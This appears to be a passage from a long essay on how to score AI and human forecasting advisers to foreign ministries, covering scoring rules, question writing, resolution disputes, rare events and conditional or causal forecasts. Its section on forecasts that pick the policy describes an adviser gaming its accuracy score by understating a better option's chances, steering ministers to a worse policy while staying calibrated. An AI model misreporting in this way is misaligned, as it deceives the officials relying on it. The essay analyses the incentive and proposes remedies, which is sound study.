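How much several small events should change a forecast depends on whether they have separate causes. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 30% chance that an alliance is weakening, or odds of 3 to 7. Three warning signs then appear, each twice as likely in a weakening alliance as in a healthy one. If the signs are independent, the odds double three times, to 24 to 7, a probability of 77%. If a single budget crisis caused all three, they count as one sign, and the odds double only once, to 6 to 7, a probability of 46%.

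Tournament organisers can score forecasts of the three signs, but not the claims that each sign is twice as likely in a weakening alliance and that the signs are independent, because nobody will ever establish for certain whether the alliance was weakening. An adviser with an excellent record of forecasting such signs could therefore still mislead the minister about the alliance itself. The cluster does at least make those two claims explicit, so officials can argue about them.

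Tetlock also suggests letting rivals write the questions. Each camp in a policy debate would submit ten or twenty questions that it expected to answer better than its opponents. To win clearly, a camp would have to do better on its opponents' questions as well as its own.

### Ranking questions by what an answer would change

Somebody still has to decide which small questions are worth asking. In a trial of what it calls conditional trees, the Forecasting Research Institute ranked them by value of information, the amount that an answer can be expected to change a long-run forecast. A standard version of the measure starts from entropy, which is 1 bit for a probability of 50% and falls to 0 at certainty:

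H(x) = −x log₂(x) − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

value of information = H(p) − q × H(p₊) − (1 − q) × H(p₋)

Here p is the current probability of the large event, and q is the probability that the small question resolves Yes. The terms p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of the large event after a Yes and after a No, respectively.

Suppose the adviser sees a 20% chance of war with the neighbour within five years, and a 25% chance that the neighbour will call up its reservists this year. A call-up would raise the chance of war to 50%, and no call-up would lower it to 10%. The value of asking about the call-up, measured as the expected reduction in uncertainty about war, is 0.722 − 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 0.469 = 0.120 bits. If the neighbour renounced the border treaty, the chance of war would rise to 60%, but the adviser sees only a 2% chance of that, so the value of asking about it is 0.011 bits. The treaty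 question is worth less than a tenth as much, though it sounds more important, because the answer will almost certainly be No, and ministers would learn almost nothing from that.

The institute also applied the method to the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Its researchers asked 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters which events would change their minds, and wrote 75 questions from the answers. Seven superforecasters and a forecaster with a comparable record but no official title then forecast each question and estimated how each answer would change their view. The researchers compared 13 of the questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative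 as the popular ones (p = 0.025).

The popular questions were easy to beat, since nobody had chosen them to shed light on extinction. The measure of informativeness also relies on eight people's predictions of how they would change their own minds, which the trial did not check. Even the best question offered only about 6% of the maximum possible information, compared with 0.3% for the best popular question. The method also took more than 20 interviews, so a ministry could use it for only a few large questions.

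Language models might do the work more cheaply. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to write one sub-question for each of 293 Polymarket questions, to be settled within a set 30-day period. A separate model found when each sub-question was settled, and the benchmark measured the value of the answer by comparing the market price over the day before with the price over the day after. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits. A random moment scored 0.007, and the largest price movement in each period, which nobody could have identified in advance, scored 0.129. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 also beat random timing, but the other five models did not do so by a significant margin. All eight models now have successors.

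Small differences in wording greatly changed how sub-questions scored. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre in 2025, one market asked whether any would be returned by the end of the year. Claude's sub-question was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek's was whether they would arrest and charge one. The price moved sharply when the police made two arrests, so Claude's question scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, after traders had already reacted, and DeepSeek's question scored 0.002 bits.

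The approach needs a market on the large question, so it can't grade an adviser's sub-questions about the health of an alliance. But it does measure part of the skill that US Army War College faculty thought might matter more than giving the right answers.

### Disputes about what happened

Precise criteria don't always prevent arguments. In June 2026 the United States and Iran announced an agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. Traders on Polymarket had bet more than $345 million on whether and when the two countries would make peace. One contract asked whether they would agree to a "permanent peace deal" by 15 June. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* quotes its rules, which required a text that would "explicitly indicate that military hostilities between the two countries have ended", or some other clear signal of a lasting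 end. Losing traders told Calcalist that the agreement had been signed only on 17 June and provided for 60 more days of talks on a final ceasefire.

Polymarket sends such disputes to holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA, who vote in proportion to their holdings. Nine of them control half the voting power, according to Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*. The token holders decided on Yes. An adviser that had told ministers to expect only an interim deal by that date, and so put a low probability on a permanent one, would have scored very badly for a forecast that many diplomats would call correct.

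Other rulings have followed a contract's wording over common sense. In January 2026 American special forces seized the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in a raid that killed 75 people. Quartz reported that Polymarket ruled this was not an invasion, because its contract required an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". A few weeks later an attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The exchange Kalshi had a market on whether he would leave office before 1 March, with an exception for death. Traders who had bet on his departure brought a $54 million class action, according to Fox Business' *Prediction market Kalshi sued over $54M Iranian leader bets*. Polymarket's equivalent market closed with far less controversy, so the same forecast could have scored differently on the two platforms.

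Such disputes are rare. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, found 558 disputed events among 140,582 on Polymarket, or 0.4%, though politics accounted for a fifth of the disputed events. They also tested whether language models could predict disputes from a question's rules. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that disputes arise mainly from messy events and conflicting reports, and less from the wording of the rules. The models may have been bad at spotting ambiguity, but if the conclusion is right, a ministry can't avoid every dispute by drafting its questions more carefully.

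### AI systems that write and settle questions

A ministry that wanted a long forecasting record on its own subjects would need hundreds of questions, and people write them slowly. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents do the whole job. One agent read a news article or a company forecast and proposed questions, and another added exact resolution criteria. Further agents then judged whether each question was worth asking, unambiguous and possible to resolve. Of 14,073 candidates, 1,499 remained. Nearly a quarter of the remaining questions were about international security, diplomacy over Gaza or Iran's nuclear programme. One was whether a NATO member would shoot down a Russian drone over NATO territory by the end of 2025.

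Bosse and colleagues used three copies of an agent built on Gemini 3 Pro to resolve the questions in January 2026, and Claude Opus 4.5 broke the tie when the copies disagreed. An expert forecaster then checked 100 of the answers by hand. Four were wrong, and three questions should have been annulled because the data they relied on didn't exist.

| | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that should be annulled | 3.9% | 1.1% to 8.4% |
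| Questions settled wrongly | 4.9% | 1.6% to 9.8% |

Metaculus annuls about 8% of its human-written questions. The agents therefore appear to be at least as careful, although the interval is too wide to show that they are better. Checking by hand took 13 minutes a question, so checking the full set would have taken about 325 hours.

The hardest questions to settle required searching a database or confirming that some little-reported event had not happened. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents found no news of it and took that as proof that it hadn't happened, when they should have checked the list. A lack of news coverage is good evidence that a war hasn't started, but much weaker evidence about sanctions, export licences and the details of treaties, which foreign ministries constantly ask about.

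The questions also had a bias that a forecaster could exploit. Many asked whether a plan announced by an institution would happen within three months, and these almost always resolved No. Outside forecasters who rated 149 of the questions accepted three-quarters, found 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as flawed.

Good Judgment was more critical of AI-written forecasting questions. In *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can't Ask the Right Questions*, Adler (2025) describes asking four chatbots to write questions about Russia's war in Ukraine. ChatGPT favoured questions about action by the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Gemini's questions depended on exact casualty figures and front-line positions being available. Claude set a 50% threshold for American and EU sanctions without explaining how to measure them, and several of Grok's questions could be settled only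 long after the fighting had ended. Adler leads the company's question-writing team, so he has an interest in the result, and he gives examples without counting how often the faults occurred. But the faults are real, and a minister could easily overlook them.

The two accounts are compatible because Adler judged what chatbots wrote when given a detailed prompt, while Bosse and colleagues discarded almost nine in ten candidate questions. But their filter kept a question only if an agent rated it "very certainly" possible to settle, so it would have removed "Is the alliance weakening?" in the first round. Automation therefore makes scorable questions easy to produce without making them any more like the minister's.

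It may be safer to automate only part of the work of settling questions. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, had three inexpensive models settle 1,189 past Kalshi questions. Combining their votes gave 83% accuracy. On the 47% of questions where all three agreed with high confidence, accuracy was 98%. Letting the models debate lowered accuracy to about 76%, because models dropped correct answers in response to confident wrong ones. A ministry could accept the unanimous, high-confidence answers and have a person settle the remaining questions, though these would probably include its most important ones.

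### Telling 1% from 5%

The organisers of the IARPA tournament chose questions whose reasonable answers lay between 10% and 90%, according to AI Impacts. This made sense for comparing forecasters, but ministers also need advice about disasters that are much less likely. Suppose that moving a brigade to the border would prevent an attack 50 times as bad as the move itself. Ministers should then move the brigade if the chance of attack is above 2%, so forecasts of 1% and 5% imply opposite policies.

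Suppose the true chance is 1% on every question. When there is no attack, the first adviser has a Brier score of 0.0001 and the second 0.0025, so the first leads by 0.0024. When there is an attack, the scores are 0.9801 and 0.9025, and the second leads by 0.0776. For one question,

average lead = 0.99 × 0.0024 − 0.01 × 0.0776 = 0.0016

spread = (0.0024 + 0.0776) × √(0.01 × 0.99) = 0.00796

As in the calculation for Metaculus's Pros and bots, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires

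(2.8 × 0.00796 / 0.0016)² ≈ 194

or about 200 independent questions. If the second adviser says 2% instead of 5%, the average lead is 16 times smaller but the spread is only four times smaller. The number needed is then 16 times as large, about 3,100.

These figures are rough because the formula assumes that the average lead follows a bell curve. With 200 questions at 1%, the expected number of attacks is two, and there is a 13% chance of none. The two advisers would be equally accurate if the true chance were 3%, and the organisers could rule that out at the usual level of significance only if they saw at most one attack in 200 questions. When the true chance is 1%, that happens only about 40% of the time. An exact test needs more questions, about 390 for 80% power.

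The log score penalizes confident mistakes heavily, but whether that makes it the better choice depends on the kind of mistake. The table uses the same rough formula to compare an adviser that correctly forecasts 1% with one that forecasts a different probability.

| The other adviser says | Questions needed, Brier score | Questions needed, log score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 350 |
| 2% | 3,100 | 3,900 |
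| 0.1% | 3,800 | 2,100 |

The log score exposes a complacent adviser faster, because one attack lowers its score so much. Tetlock likened to capital punishment the infinite penalty for giving 0% to an event that then happens. The log score exposes an alarmist adviser more slowly, because a rare attack raises the alarmist's score a lot and makes the results noisier. That matters because language models tend to overestimate rare events in simulations.

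Wrongly resolved questions do far more damage to comparisons of rare-event forecasts than to ordinary comparisons. In the sample of 100 that the expert checked for Bosse and colleagues, the agents recorded one Yes that should have been No. If one in every hundred questions that should resolve No is recorded as Yes, events with a true chance of 1% will appear to happen about 2% of the time. An adviser that forecasts 2% will then beat one that correctly forecasts 1%, however many questions there are. Distinguishing 1% from 5% will take about 1,500 questions, compared with 200 if there were no such errors.

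A tournament would take too long to collect 3,100 questions about war. The world has roughly 300 land borders between countries. If each carried a 1% risk of war per year and the tournament asked about all of them every year, it would need about ten years, far longer than any one model stays in use.

The questions would not be independent either. One war can draw in several neighbours, and a border that is quiet this year will probably be quiet next year for the same reasons. If any two of n questions have outcomes with a correlation of r, they are worth only

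n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent questions. Bosse and colleagues' set includes 121 questions on diplomacy over the Gaza war. Only 2% of the pairs they sampled within topics asked about the same event with minor variations, but a ceasefire or its collapse could change dozens of answers at once. With a correlation of just 0.1, the 121 would be worth about nine.

A ministry could instead score its adviser on more common events that often come before wars, such as mobilisations, embassy evacuations and cross-border shootings. Within a year or two, this would expose an adviser that understood little about the region. But it would not test the adviser's estimate of how often a border shooting leads to war, and two advisers may agree on everything else while one estimates 1% and the other 5%.

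## Forecasts of what happens if a policy is adopted

A good record of forecasting mobilisations and border shootings suggests that an adviser understands the region. But ministers can't learn from that record what a public warning would do. They need two conditional forecasts, one of what happens if they issue a warning and one of what happens if they stay silent.

### Scoring half a forecast

Metaculus calls a question of this kind a conditional pair, and its Conditional Cup offered forecasters a new pair every week. Each forecaster gives one probability of an attack if the government issues a warning and another if it stays silent. Once the government has chosen, the organisers void the forecast whose condition was not met and score the other as usual. So if the government issues a warning, an adviser that forecast 20% with a warning and 40% without gets the same score as one that forecast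 20% and 95%.

Prediction markets can do the same thing by refunding trades when the condition isn't met, but few of them offer such questions. Alexander says this is because refunds are a nuisance and customers would rather bet on sport.

Over a long run of crises the void forecasts matter less, because governments sometimes warn and sometimes don't. Let c₁ be how often attacks follow warnings and c₀ how often they follow silence, and let q₁ and q₀ be the adviser's forecasts of the two. The expected Brier score per crisis is

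P(warning) × [c₁(1 − c₁) + (q₁ − c₁)²] + P(silence) × [c₀(1 − c₀) + (q₀ − c₀)²]

The squared terms are the usual penalties for misreporting, multiplied by the probability of each course of action. An adviser whose forecast for silence is off by 20 percentage points has an expected penalty of 0.04 if ministers are sure to stay silent, 0.0004 if there is a 1% chance that they will, and zero if they are sure to warn. Boeken and colleagues prove the general result that, as long as the forecasts don't influence events, honest reporting is still the best strategy for conditional forecasts under a proper scoring rule, but the rule penalises errors only for actions that have some chance of being taken.

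A record built from conditional pairs could therefore help a ministry check an adviser's forecasts about sanctions, which governments sometimes impose and sometimes only threaten. It would be almost no help in checking forecasts about a pre-emptive strike on a nuclear power.

### Why attacks follow warnings

A correct answer to a conditional question can badly mislead ministers, even where both courses are common. Suppose tension with the neighbour is high in 30% of crises and low in the rest, and the government usually issues a warning when tension is high.

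| Tension | Share of crises | Government warns | Attack if it warns | Attack if it stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30% | 90% of the time | 30% | 40% |
| Low | 70% | 10% of the time | 1% | 2% |

A warning makes an attack less likely in both rows. In 10,000 such crises, the government warns in 2,700 high-tension crises, 810 of which end in attack, and in 700 low-tension crises, 7 of which do. An observer would see 817 attacks after 3,400 warnings, or 24%. The government stays silent in 300 high-tension crises, 120 of which end in attack, and in 6,300 low-tension crises, 126 of which do. The observer would see 246 attacks after 6,600 silences, or just under 4%.

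If the government warned in every crisis, 9.7% of them would end in attack, compared with 13.4% if it never warned. A perfect conditional forecaster would still put the chance of attack at 24% with a warning and 4% without. Both forecasts are correct, but a minister who took them to be the effect of a warning would wrongly conclude that it makes an attack six times as likely.

The scoring rule also favors the misleading forecasts. Under the formula above, the causal figures, 9.7% and 13.4%, have an expected Brier score of 0.099, while the misleading pair, 24% and 4%, has a better score of 0.086. A tournament of conditional questions would therefore rank the adviser that gave ministers the numbers they needed below the one that didn't. That ranking would be correct under the tournament's rules, because the question was about what happens in crises where the government warns.

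Alexander gives a domestic example. Suppose forecasters expect the American economy to do badly if the Democrats win an election. The reason may be that a bad economy would lead voters to choose the Democrats. This problem does not depend on the forecasters' skill. When Boeken and colleagues turn to decision-making, they avoid it by assuming that the action and the outcome have no common cause.

### Averaging over the tension

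Statisticians call a common cause like tension a confounder, and the standard remedy is to ask for all four attack probabilities in the table and average each column, weighting the rows by how common they are:

if the government warns: 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 1% = 9.7%

if it stays silent: 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 2% = 13.4%

The conditional forecasts went wrong because they weighted tense and calm crises differently. Tension was high in 79% of the crises with a warning but in only 5% of those without one, so the comparison was mostly between tense crises and calm ones.

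Ministers who know how tense the situation is can compare 30% with 40% if it is tense, or 1% with 2% if it is calm, instead of using the average. By the earlier rule, a warning is worth its side effects in a tense situation only if an attack would be more than ten times as bad as those side effects, and in a calm one only if it would be more than 100 times as bad.

Real crises have many confounders. Researchers from the Forecasting Research Institute and others working on the problem told Alexander that a causal forecast is basically a combination of conditional ones, so an AI system could make more of them. Ten yes-or-no factors, such as whether an election is coming or the harvest has failed, produce 1,024 combinations, and forecasting each one with and without a warning takes 2,048 forecasts. No human panel would agree to make that many, but a model could do it with some extra computing.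 Only one of the 2,048 forecasts could then be scored against what happened.

The averaging also depends on the adviser choosing the right factors and measuring them well. Suppose the adviser can't see the tension, only press reports that describe it correctly 80% of the time. Averaging over the press reports gives 20% with a warning and 5% without, so the warning still looks dangerous. Any adviser without access to the secret intelligence that prompts governments to warn is likely to have this problem.

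Adjusting for more factors can also make the estimate worse if the warning affects those factors. If warnings work by persuading the neighbour to pull back its tanks, an adviser that analysed crises in which the tanks left separately from those in which they stayed would find that the warning made little difference in either group. This comparison leaves out the warning's effect on whether the tanks left.

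And sometimes one of the four numbers has nothing behind it. If the government always warned when tension was high, no crisis would ever test the 40%. Even with the figures in the table, a tense crisis in which the government stays silent comes up only 3% of the time. Take a rival adviser that thinks warnings have no effect on a tense neighbour, and so gives 30% for silence too. The correct adviser's average lead in those crises is 0.1² = 0.01, the spread is 0.20 × √(0.4 × 0.6) = 0.098, and the usual calculation for an 80% chance of detecting the difference gives

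(2.8 × 0.098 / 0.01)² ≈ 750

tense and silent crises, which means waiting for about 25,000 crises in all. Yet whether a warning restrains a tense neighbour is exactly what the ministers asked.

The post *forecasting the way i think about it* argues that people asked to hold all else equal are "hardly forecasting anymore", because the policy will never be the only thing that changes, so nobody can score their answers. This objection is right about any single crisis, but a causal forecast doesn't require the rest of the world to stay the same. If the policy is a warning, for example, the forecast should include investors fleeing and allies objecting in response. The comparison only has to exclude the reasons for issuing the warning, and an experiment can do that on average by assigning the treatment at random.

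### When the adviser's number picks the policy

In these examples the ministers ignored the adviser. Now suppose they listen to it, as in the earlier case where an adviser improved its score by exaggerating the danger in a warning. The ministers want the neighbour to withdraw its troops within 90 days, and they have two options. Option A, a resolution at the UN Security Council, would work 5% of the time. Option B, a private offer through a third country, would work 60% of the time. The ministers will take whichever option the adviser rates higher.

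An honest adviser forecasts a 5% chance that the troops go home if the ministers go to the Security Council and a 60% chance if they make the private offer. The ministers make the offer, and the adviser's expected Brier score (lower is better) is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If an adviser instead reports 4% for the offer, the ministers go to the Security Council, and its expected score is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, about a fifth of the honest adviser's. Over 100 such crises, the troops would go home about five times instead of 60.

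The second adviser said that the resolution would work 5% of the time, and it did, so the adviser is perfectly calibrated on every forecast that anyone can check.

The adviser might sincerely believe that private diplomacy is hopeless, and a ministry that tried several advisers and kept the one with the lowest loss would still keep this one. With these scores, an adviser has an incentive to recommend the worse option whenever that option's chance of success is further from 50% than the better option's. The incentive does no harm when the best course is nearly certain to work, but it causes trouble when the best course is a gamble and the alternative is a predictable failure, as is often the case in diplomacy.

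Forecasters who are paid only for improving on earlier forecasts can still gain by lying. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that asks a market whether to invest in solar or wind power. The market currently gives solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind a 40% chance. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one-third chance. If the trader says so, the company chooses wind, and the trader earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the trader also claims that wind is certain to lose money, the company chooses solar, and the trader expects to earn a reward for correcting the solar forecast.

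In 2010, the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed that this fault extends beyond particular scoring formulas. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, if the decision-maker always settles on one option for certain, no scoring rule can make complete honesty a forecaster's single best strategy. This is because, as with conditional pairs, the forecaster is not penalised for giving a false number for the rejected option.

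A weaker requirement is that honesty be among the best strategies and that every best strategy be accurate about the option the ministers take. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) restates Othman and Sandholm's proof that even this is impossible when ministers always pick the option with the best forecast and the same formula scores every option. Boeken and colleagues show more generally that if the forecasts can influence the choice in any way, ordinary scoring rules can reward a false forecast even about the option that ministers take.

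### Lotteries and weights

Chen and colleagues proved that the incentive to forecast honestly can be restored if every option keeps some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts, and the organisers divide each score by the chance the chosen option had of being picked. In the example, ministers might follow the adviser's preference 90% of the time and take the other option 10% of the time.

| What the ministers do | Honest adviser's expected loss | Expected loss of an adviser that reports 4% for B |
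|---|---|---|
| Always take the higher-rated option | 0.240 | 0.048 |
| Take it 90% of the time, with ordinary scores | 0.221 | 0.098 |
| Take it 90% of the time, and divide each score by the chance of that option | 0.288 | 0.601 |

The middle row shows that a lottery alone isn't enough, because the false forecast about B gets tested only one time in ten. Dividing each score by the option's chance of being chosen corrects for this. When the 10% option comes up, its score counts ten times, so on average each option counts as though ministers had tried both. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for every question if any of them might be marked and those less likely to be marked carry more weight.

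The lottery also removes confounding. If a lottery with known odds determined when to warn, warnings would be unrelated to how tense the neighbour was, and attacks would follow 9.7% of warnings and 13.4% of decisions not to warn. The conditional and causal forecasts would then be equal.

Under the lottery, ministers must sometimes do what they believe to be wrong. In the example, this lowers the neighbour's rate of withdrawal from 60% to 54.5%. Shrinking the lottery to 1% would make its average effect on outcomes very small, but the scores would become much more erratic. If the lottery picked the Security Council and the resolution succeeded, the honest adviser's loss on that one question would be 0.95² × 100, or about 90, on a scale that normally ends at 1. Hardly any minister with an army on the border would let a lottery choose the less promising response, even once in a hundred crises.

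A foreign ministry could safely randomise many of its decisions, such as which embassies try a new way of asking for a consular visit, or whether a routine protest goes by letter or in person. An adviser could build a track record of forecasting the effects of those decisions. But that record would cover only small matters, so relying on it would mean trading relevance for rigour, as the writers of ordinary tournament questions do.

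Ministers' choices may already be partly random, and an organiser could try to use that randomness instead of a lottery. But the organiser would have to estimate how likely each choice had been, and Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone can do that without biasing the scores. They offer another method, which subtracts from each score an estimate of the uncertainty that no forecaster could have avoided. In the example, this removes the full 0.24 for the honest adviser and 0.0475 for the other. Both then expect a penalty of zero, so an adviser neither gains nor loses by giving the false forecast. The estimate also needs at least two comparable crises in which ministers took the same option, and in practice many more.

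### Paying for results

Ministers can avoid the lottery if they reward the adviser for good outcomes instead of accuracy. Suppose the adviser gets one point if the troops leave and none if they stay. Recommending the private offer then earns 0.60 points on average and recommending the resolution earns 0.05, so the adviser does best by recommending the offer. Chen and colleagues show that this kind of scheme can obtain an honest recommendation for a wide range of goals a decision-maker might have, including getting the best average result.

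Ministers can no longer rely on most of the adviser's numbers. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) cites a result by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer that, when the reports drive the decision, only the expected value of the recommended action can be elicited truthfully. The ministers would learn that the private offer is best and how well to expect it to go. They could not rely on anything the adviser said about the Security Council, including whether that option was a close second or a waste of time.

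Boeken and colleagues' combined reward, which adds an accuracy score to the points for good results, also gets an accurate forecast for the chosen option. It works only if the accuracy score is worth less than the gap between any two options. Here the gap is 0.55, so the accuracy score can be worth up to half a point. The honest adviser then expects 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.98, and one that understates the private offer's chances expects 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.53. If the options worked 60% and 58% of the time, the accuracy score would have to be worth less than 0.02. Ministers would also need to know a lower limit for the gap before consulting the adviser, even though the size of the gap is much of what they want to find out.

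Rewarding an AI adviser for good results is useful for training it but is a poor way to compare it with other advisers. An adviser to a country with peaceful neighbours will receive more reward than a better adviser to a country with hostile ones, so a ministry that treated the rewards as a track record would mistake the country's location for the adviser's skill.

*Joint Scoring Rules* takes a different approach, making two or more forecasters compete. Each gains only by beating the others, and ministers choose the option to which any forecaster gives the highest probability of success. Suppose one adviser reports 4% for the private offer and its rival reports an honest 60%. The ministers make the offer, and the first adviser's expected loss is 0.24 + 0.56² = 0.55, against its rival's 0.24. Steering ministers towards an option whose outcome is easy to predict doesn't help an adviser, because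 its rival forecasts the same outcome.

The proof covers competent advisers who choose their reports strategically. Sincere mistakes are more dangerous under this rule, because ministers always follow the most optimistic adviser. If one adviser wrongly gave a commando raid a 90% chance of success, ministers would launch the raid, and the adviser would lose its points afterwards. Two copies of the same model would also make poor rivals, because they share the same mistakes.

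### How well models answer "what if" questions

There is little evidence on how well AI systems make conditional forecasts, and the most direct evidence is second-hand. Alexander reported in November 2026 that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested this about a year earlier and found that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The systems seemed not to fully understand what a conditional was. The researchers expected this to improve gradually. They thought AI systems were still worse at conditional forecasts than the top superforecasters, and would not guess whether the systems were better or worse than an average smart person.

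The institute is preparing a benchmark of conditional forecasts and expected to have results within a few months. Until those results are out, the parity it announced in July applies only to unconditional questions. The field also changes a lot in a year, so the earlier finding may be a poor guide to the systems that now lead ForecastBench.

The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to publish conditional forecasts from AI. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which four leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, estimate the risk of global catastrophes. Each model also predicts how capable the best AI will be in six months, then estimates the risk again assuming progress is at the 75th percentile of that prediction. Under this assumption, the forecast probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times the models' main forecast of 0.47%.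 The increase is about two in a thousand, too small for events by 2030 to show whether it was right. The accompanying white paper adds what the institute calls preliminary forecasts conditional on policies.

Researchers can also test models on policies whose effects have already been measured. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) gave four models 40 such cases from economics and social science, ten times each under five prompts. The models answered Yes or No questions correctly 98.7% of the time. When they had to say whether the policy had raised something, lowered it or made no significant difference, they were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. On these harder questions, GPT-5.2 was right 94.3% of the time and the older GPT-4.1 was right 51.7% of the time.

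These aren't forecasts, because the studies date from 1990 to 2020 and He chose ones prominent enough to be in the models' training data. He found no link between how often a study had been cited and how well the models did on it, and took that as a sign that they weren't simply remembering. But since all the studies were well known, the test had little chance of finding such a link.

The models' mistakes are more informative than their average accuracy. Models were right only 39% of the time about a famous experiment in which nurseries began to fine parents for collecting their children late, and more parents came late. A public threat that makes a neighbouring country more determined would be a similar surprise. The models were also easily swayed by claims in the prompt. When the prompt mentioned an invented consensus among analysts that the policy had had no effect, accuracy on the harder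 questions fell to 34.2%, about the level of guessing. If a minister asks whether a warning would work and adds that officials all think it would make no difference, the model may simply repeat the officials' opinion.

For policies not yet adopted, researchers need an estimate of what would happen without them. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) builds one for a crowdsourced fact-checking system on the Chinese social network Weibo. For each of five rule changes, a statistical model used the pattern of daily activity before the change to project what activity would have been without it. The answer to each of 40 questions depended on whether real activity ended up at least 20% above the projection, at least 20% below it, or in between. Language models and 12 people familiar with the system answered the questions using the same material, which stopped at the date of the change.

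A foreign ministry could do something similar with border shootings or asylum claims, which happen often enough to have a pattern, but not with wars. The answer key also depends on the accuracy of the projection, and the measured effect includes the effects of anything else that happened in the same week as the policy. The researchers set the 20% threshold after looking at how the answers were distributed, and the 40 questions share five events, so they amount to far fewer than 40 independent tests. Researchers can replay the same events with and without the policy only in a simulated world, such as that of *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026).

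### Conditional forecasts for sale

Some companies already offer conditional forecasts as a feature, without waiting for the benchmarks. Alexander names three: FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen. A FutureSearch user states an outcome and a condition, and the system forecasts the outcome once with the condition and once without.

FutureSearch's guide to the service, *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, gives no accuracy figures, and one piece of its advice on reading the results is wrong as a general rule. According to the guide, if the two forecasts are nearly identical, the condition doesn't bear on the outcome, which is "a real finding". But if the government in the earlier table of tense and calm crises had warned in 53% of tense ones and 40% of calm ones, the chance of attack would be 11.5% with or without a warning. A customer following the guide would conclude that warnings make no difference,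 even though they would cut the risk from 13.4% to 9.7%.

The same guide sends customers who control whether the condition happens to a separate tool for decisions, and FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* says that conditional questions measure correlation. The company claims to produce causal forecasts when four assumptions hold: one person or body decides, the forecaster has the full context, the decision will be made soon, and it is hard to undo.

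The assumptions are sensible. If the adviser knows everything that the ministers know and they decide today, the adviser learns nothing more about the neighbour from their choice to warn, and the confounding disappears. A public warning is hard to undo, but a foreign ministry would struggle to provide full context, since it would have to give a commercial service the intelligence that made it consider a warning in the first place. A good record on plain questions doesn't validate the causal step, although FutureSearch calls its forecaster "empirically validated". Alexander notes that at least one company already builds causal forecasts out of many conditional ones, and that no studies show how well this works.

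A customer can check whether an adviser's forecasts are consistent with each other without waiting for any outcome. Suppose an adviser puts the chance of a government warning at 34%, the chance of an attack at 24% with a warning and 4% without, and the overall chance of an attack at 15%. The first three numbers imply an overall chance of 0.34 × 24% + 0.66 × 4% = 10.8%, so the four can't all be right. Someone could sell the adviser a one-dollar bet on an attack for 15 cents, then buy it back for 10.8 cents in two pieces, one covering an attack after a warning and the other an attack without one. They would keep 4.2 cents whatever happened. Economists call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

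In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured how inconsistent a model's forecasts are by the largest guaranteed profit of this kind. They found substantial inconsistency in models' forecasts of events drawn from stock returns. The inconsistency grew when the events had more logical connections, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold. Neither result is reassuring for a ministry, because its questions about a crisis are closely connected and come with a lot of background.

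FutureSearch's system makes its two forecasts together, which should keep them consistent with each other. But an adviser's forecasts can be consistent and still be wrong about the neighbour. The 24% and 4% that made warnings look dangerous are consistent with an overall risk of 10.8%, and the 5% and 4% that would lead ministers to go to the Security Council are consistent with an overall chance of success between those two figures.

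## Testing counterfactual judgment in simulated worlds

If the government issues its warning and the neighbour's troops go home, the foreign minister will say that the warning worked. The opposition will say that the neighbour was bluffing and would have withdrawn anyway. They disagree about a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the warning. An AI adviser can offer an opinion too, but no resolution criteria could settle the matter, because nobody can observe that outcome.

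Attaching a number to a counterfactual claim doesn't make it checkable. In *What Went Wrong?* (2020), a review of three decades of relations between the United States and China, former American deputy secretary of state James Steinberg quotes a passage about Germany's 1940 plan for invading France. According to the passage, the odds were at least two to one against Germany settling on that plan without its intelligence analysis. That puts the chance at no more than a third, which is as precise as many tournament forecasts. But Germany made the choice only once, and it had the analysis, so the estimate can't be scored.

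People tend to assume whatever counterfactual suits them. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*, Tetlock recalled that American conservatives thought the Cold War would have gone on without Ronald Reagan, while liberals thought the Soviet economy was collapsing anyway and Reagan had wasted hundreds of billions of dollars. He compared this to running a drug trial and making up the results for the control group.

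### IARPA's FOCUS programme

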